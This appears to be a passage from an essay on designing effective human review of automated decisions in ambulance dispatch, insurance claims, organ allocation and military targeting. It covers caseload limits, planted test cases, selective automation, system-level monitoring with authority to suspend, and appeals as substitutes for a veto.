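A limit on cases per reviewer protects the time needed for each review. The service measures how long a proper review takes, sets an hourly maximum, and decides in advance what happens to cases above it. It can call in another reviewer, make the cases wait, or let them through with a record that nobody checked them. The Cigna director who denied 121,000 claims in two months could have reviewed only about 10,000 at two minutes each. A limit would have forced Cigna to hire more doctors, pay more claims, or admit that no doctor had reviewed most of the denials.

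Software can also free up time by taking over some of the work of reading scans. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes two breast-screening trials in which AI replaced some of the usual double reading. Human reading fell by 44 per cent in one trial and 46 per cent in the other, with equivalent diagnostic performance, and a radiologist remained accountable. This makes a veto easier to use only if the hospital lets the remaining reader keep some of the time saved.

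More time doesn't help a reviewer who has only the software's record. To meet the information condition, designers can list what the software used and show the reviewer at least one source it didn't use, such as the recording of the call, the patient's account of her tablets or a new satellite photograph. The reviewer must consult that source before approving. This takes about 20 seconds for a recording and perhaps a day for a photograph, so it suits planned strikes better than emergency calls.

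Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing data next to past values and a baseline. For example, a marathon runner's slow resting heart rate can keep setting off a hospital alarm, and the runner's own baseline shows that the threshold is wrong for that patient. They based their advice on 120 articles and practitioners' feedback, and did not test whether it leads to better decisions. Context also isn't independent evidence if it comes from the same faulty record, since a record with the wrong building would bring up the wrong building's history.

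### Test cases and training with known errors

A service can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them cases whose right answers it already knows. Experts write the cases, attach a correct or incorrect recommendation to each, and check that other experts agree. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, three doctors designed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. When they tried the cases on colleagues, 93 per cent of the colleagues' judgements about whether the AI's advice was safe matched the designers' ratings.

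The test also has to include correct recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counts "corrective overrides", where the advice is wrong, and "detrimental overrides", where it is right. These counts give the catch rate and the false override rate. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows why both rates matter. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

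When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers chose the right category 45.5 per cent of the time, and inexperienced readers 19.8 per cent. These figures correspond to c·g in the break-even formula, because a reader had to reject the wrong category and find the right one. When the suggestion was right, very experienced readers were correct 82.3 per cent of the time and inexperienced readers 79.7 per cent, so they rejected about 18 and 20 per cent of good suggestions respectively.

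With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 cases, the most experienced readers' changes would make the results about one percentage point more accurate than the software alone, while the inexperienced readers' changes would make them about eight points less accurate. If only 10 per cent of suggestions were wrong and the most experienced readers behaved the same way, their changes would lower accuracy by about 11 points. A hospital that measured only the catch rate would miss these losses.

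Test cases take time from real ones. For the nurse who receives 24 recommendations an hour and can review 30, one extra test case an hour raises the average wait from 8 minutes to 10. A service could run its tests in quiet hours, but would then overestimate the catch rate on a busy night. Testing also needs many cases. With 50 wrong recommendations and a catch rate of 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. At one planted error per shift, it would take months to learn much about one nurse, though less time to measure a whole team.

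The same cases can serve as training. Reviewers see how the software fails, decide whether to override it, and are told the correct answer immediately. This is meant to improve their judgement and their knowledge of the system, but the evidence that it works is indirect. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, but their training may not be the reason. Trainers should include correct recommendations and state the real error rate, because reviewers who see an error in every third exercise may expect the same rate at work.

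### Making agreement as costly as refusal

A service can strengthen the reviewer's authority by asking for the same short reason whether they accept or refuse a recommendation, and by auditing the same share of acceptances and refusals.

In the earlier example, where four in five wrong acceptances went unnoticed, a dispatcher who considered only the consequences for themselves would override only when more than 92 per cent sure of an error. Asking for a reason for acceptances as well as overrides would lower that threshold to 83 per cent. Doing that and also checking acceptances as thoroughly as overrides would lower it to 50 per cent.

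Requiring the same paperwork for accepting a recommendation as for vetoing it adds substantial delay because reviewers accept most recommendations. If the paperwork adds ten seconds to each two-minute review, the average wait at 24 arrivals an hour rises from 8 minutes to 14. A service could limit the delay by asking for reasons in only a random sample of cases, provided the sample includes both acceptances and vetoes.

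In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice, and decided whether to revise. Those who saw an on-screen reminder of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed were right 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent in the control group. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no difference (59.6 per cent).

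Physicians who received the reminders changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so the reminders did not work by encouraging refusals. The physicians may instead have reconsidered their own mistakes. Each group had only 24 people, and Liu and Wu point out that reminders could lose their effect as people get used to them. Reviewers may also dislike the extra effort. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that making people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, even though they rate such measures less favourably. A hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that kept the veto working.

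### Automating the confident cases

Selective automation gives up the veto over some cases so that people can spend their time on the others. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to divide the cases, using their fact-checking experiment. For each statement, the AI gives a probability x that it is true. They assume that x is calibrated, so that 80 per cent of the statements rated at 0.8 are true. Following the AI then gives the right answer with probability

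max(x, 1 − x)

which is 0.8 when x is 0.8 and 0.9 when x is 0.1. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. The service should automate a case if max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person.

People who weighed the prediction properly would never do worse than the AI on average, because they could always copy it, so automating any of the decisions would not improve accuracy. In the experiment, though, people did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. V curved upwards towards both ends, which in this model means that people should see the exact prediction for every case they decide.

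A service can estimate how a new arrangement would perform without trying it, using only V and the spread of the AI's predictions. This works if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the service selected the case. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by running five arrangements with about 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements. For comparison, the table also includes the accuracy of the AI working alone.

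| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of only three ratings | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the prediction | 74.9% |

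The original estimates came within 1.6 points of the result for every arrangement. Selective automation scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone and 2.6 points higher than people with the AI's help. It cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the prediction on uncertain cases made almost no difference, presumably because a prediction near even odds gives them little information.

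The fact-checkers under-used the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting their overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. In an earlier study, by contrast, professional radiologists judged their own knowledge fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Dispatchers might resemble the radiologists more than the fact-checkers.

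People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. Spending less effort did little harm overall, but on statements the AI rated as probably false, it made people's own information about three points less accurate. A human check on confident cases may therefore be weakest where a service relies on it to catch surprises. Nearly all the loss of accuracy in the Swedish trial also came from overrides of confident recommendations.

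With GPT-5.6 Sol, the predicted share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent, and the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4.

### The confident errors that nobody sees

When the software is confident but wrong, no person sees the case. In the experiment, the best policy automated a statement that the AI rated only 70 per cent likely to be true, and three in ten such statements are false. Accepting that risk made sense only because the participants would have made even more mistakes. In triage, a missed stroke does far more harm than a needless urgent response, so the thresholds would have to reflect how much harm each kind of error does. The method allows this if the service can measure that harm.

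Facts the software lacks are harder to deal with. The ambulance software could rate the woman's fall as minor with high confidence because nothing on the form suggests a stroke. A calibrated prediction is right on average over similar records, but the few exceptions may be the patients whose crucial symptom has no box on the form. Agarwal and colleagues note that people add nothing beyond full automation if they have only part of the AI's information. Their participants had largely separate information, yet still did worse on cases where the AI was confident because they gave their own information too much weight. A dispatcher who heard slurred speech has a more specific reason to object than someone with a vague feeling about a Wikipedia fact.

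A service could answer the objection in two ways. It could let any call-taker pull a case out of automation by naming a fact the form omits, which would protect the patient in that case. It could also protect later patients by sending a random sample of automated cases to reviewers who don't see the software's answer. If 1 per cent of confident decisions are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about five errors. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a rise to 5 per cent, but not one to 1.5 per cent.

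### Setting limits in advance and watching the whole system

Sometimes nobody can review individual cases in time. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish list the military reasons: an enemy may jam communications, a defence may have to respond too fast for human review, and the number of systems or the complexity of their data may exceed what people can handle. In such cases, commanders can exercise control in advance by limiting where, when and how a system operates and by setting conditions under which it must abort.

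An ambulance service can do the same. Its medical director decides how to weigh chest pain against a possible stroke, sets the score that triggers an urgent response, and excludes categories such as young children from automatic ranking. The director then runs the rules on past calls and looks at who would have waited. This meets the time condition, because the director has weeks instead of seconds, and it gives the decision to someone with authority over policy. But the rules omit any fact that nobody foresaw. The trial run matters because people are poor at predicting what their own rules will do. In the Dutch pandemic experiment, participants who only instructed the software in advance kept to the guidelines no better than when they worked alone.

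Boardman and McNeish call it "nominal human control" when a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb blame. The term applies equally to a director who signs off thresholds without understanding them and a nurse who approves a list without reading it.

Once the system is running, somebody has to compare its decisions with a baseline, including how many patients it places at each level, how they fare afterwards, and whether this differs between groups. This can reveal errors that no single case shows, such as the one in the cost-based algorithm, but the audit needs enough cases to detect a change. If the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, an audit of 1,000 cases should find about 40 errors instead of 20, which is a clear signal. An audit of 100 would find about four instead of two, which could easily be chance.

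The monitor also needs authority to suspend the whole system, on grounds written down beforehand so that a manager can't dispute them on a busy night. Suspension is practical only if the service can work without the software. Staff who haven't ranked patients unaided for years may do it badly, so the service has to fund regular practice.

### Should officers monitor instead of veto?

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, would make such monitoring the officer's main job in combat. He accepts that human checks can work in traffic management or service delivery, where people can see errors and revisit decisions. But he argues that in combat, a last-minute override is the least reliable way to correct a system's mistakes.

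His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van have to judge it by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Any rule also has to trade missed threats against harm to civilians. He thinks senior people should settle that balance beforehand through doctrine and law, so that it doesn't depend on how each soldier reacts under stress. Officers would then watch for strange outputs or attacks that drift from the expected pattern, and step in when the system as a whole is failing.

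He answers the objection that every battle is new by arguing that a situation too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data will probably be too unfamiliar for a tired operator as well. He would share accountability among everyone who designs, buys, tests and uses the system, with consequences that depend on whether a person made an honest mistake, was negligent or knowingly did wrong. He thinks this fits Directive 3000.09, which doesn't specify where human judgement must be exercised.

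The argument is persuasive for a crew like the Patriot battery's, which had one minute to decide and little evidence against the software's judgment. But Santoro limits it to operators who know no more than the system, and a soldier who sees children climbing out of the van knows more. Engineers could in principle teach a model to recognise the scene, but that doesn't help if they haven't done so. Monitoring also misses isolated errors. The school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and one wrong building would hardly have changed any pattern an officer was watching, though a new photograph of the building could have revealed the error.

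A moral objection remains even if the system makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. A general who accepts that one identification in 50 will be wrong has approved an error rate without considering whether the people in a particular van should die. Santoro's account of responsibility identifies who must answer for the strike afterwards, but nobody has considered the passengers' case. He could reply that an operator with ten seconds and the same screen doesn't consider it either, and that civilians whom a better system would spare also have moral claims. That reply works where real consideration is impossible, but it doesn't justify skipping it when planners have had days to review a strike.

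### When an appeal can replace a veto

An appeal puts human review after the decision, which gives the reviewer more time and lets the person affected supply missing facts. An appeal can replace a veto if that person learns of the decision, can reach somebody with the power to change it, and can get back what the decision took away. An insurer can still pay for a completed medical test seven months later, but back payments of income support often don't restore what was lost, because they can't undo an eviction.

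Appeals also work only if people use them. If patients with wrong denials appealed and won at the rates reported for Cigna, appeals would correct about 4 such denials in 100, while a reviewer who caught 40 per cent of them would stop 40. An insurer could narrow the gap by telling patients exactly why it refused, accepting appeals by telephone, and automatically sending large denials to a second reviewer. Each of these measures would add to the costs that automation was meant to cut.

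Appeals can't replace a veto when the loss is permanent before anyone hears them, as with a missile strike or a stroke patient's wait for an ambulance. A transplant programme can offer the next suitable kidney to a patient it wrongly skipped, if dialysis keeps that patient alive, but someone else then waits longer. When the loss is permanent, an appeal can still correct the rule for later cases, but it protects the person affected now only if it works as a veto and stops the decision until it is heard, as in a quick appeal before a hospital takes away a ventilator.

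The table shows which designs suit each kind of decision. Wherever a person keeps a veto, the service also needs test cases and needs to review acceptances as closely as refusals.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | What the reviewer alone knows | Design that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against incoming missiles | Seconds | No | Usually nothing | Limits set in advance, monitoring, and authority to suspend the system |
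| Sending an ambulance | Minutes | Only until the crew starts treatment | What the caller said and how it sounded | Send at once, with spare reviewer time and a right to divert the crew |
| Choosing between similar low-urgency patients | Minutes | Partly | Little beyond the record | Automate confident cases, give people the rest, and audit a random sample |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Minutes | Usually, by moving the patient up | How the patient looks and what the patient says | Nurse judges first, and a colleague settles disagreements |
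| Allocating an organ | Hours | No | The patient's current condition | Rules set in advance, approval before allocation, and exceptions that an auditor can check |
| Striking a planned target | Days | No | Nothing, unless the reviewer seeks new evidence | No approval without a recent, independent source |
| Paying for completed care | Weeks | Yes | Little, but the patient and doctor know more | Caseload limits and an easy appeal |
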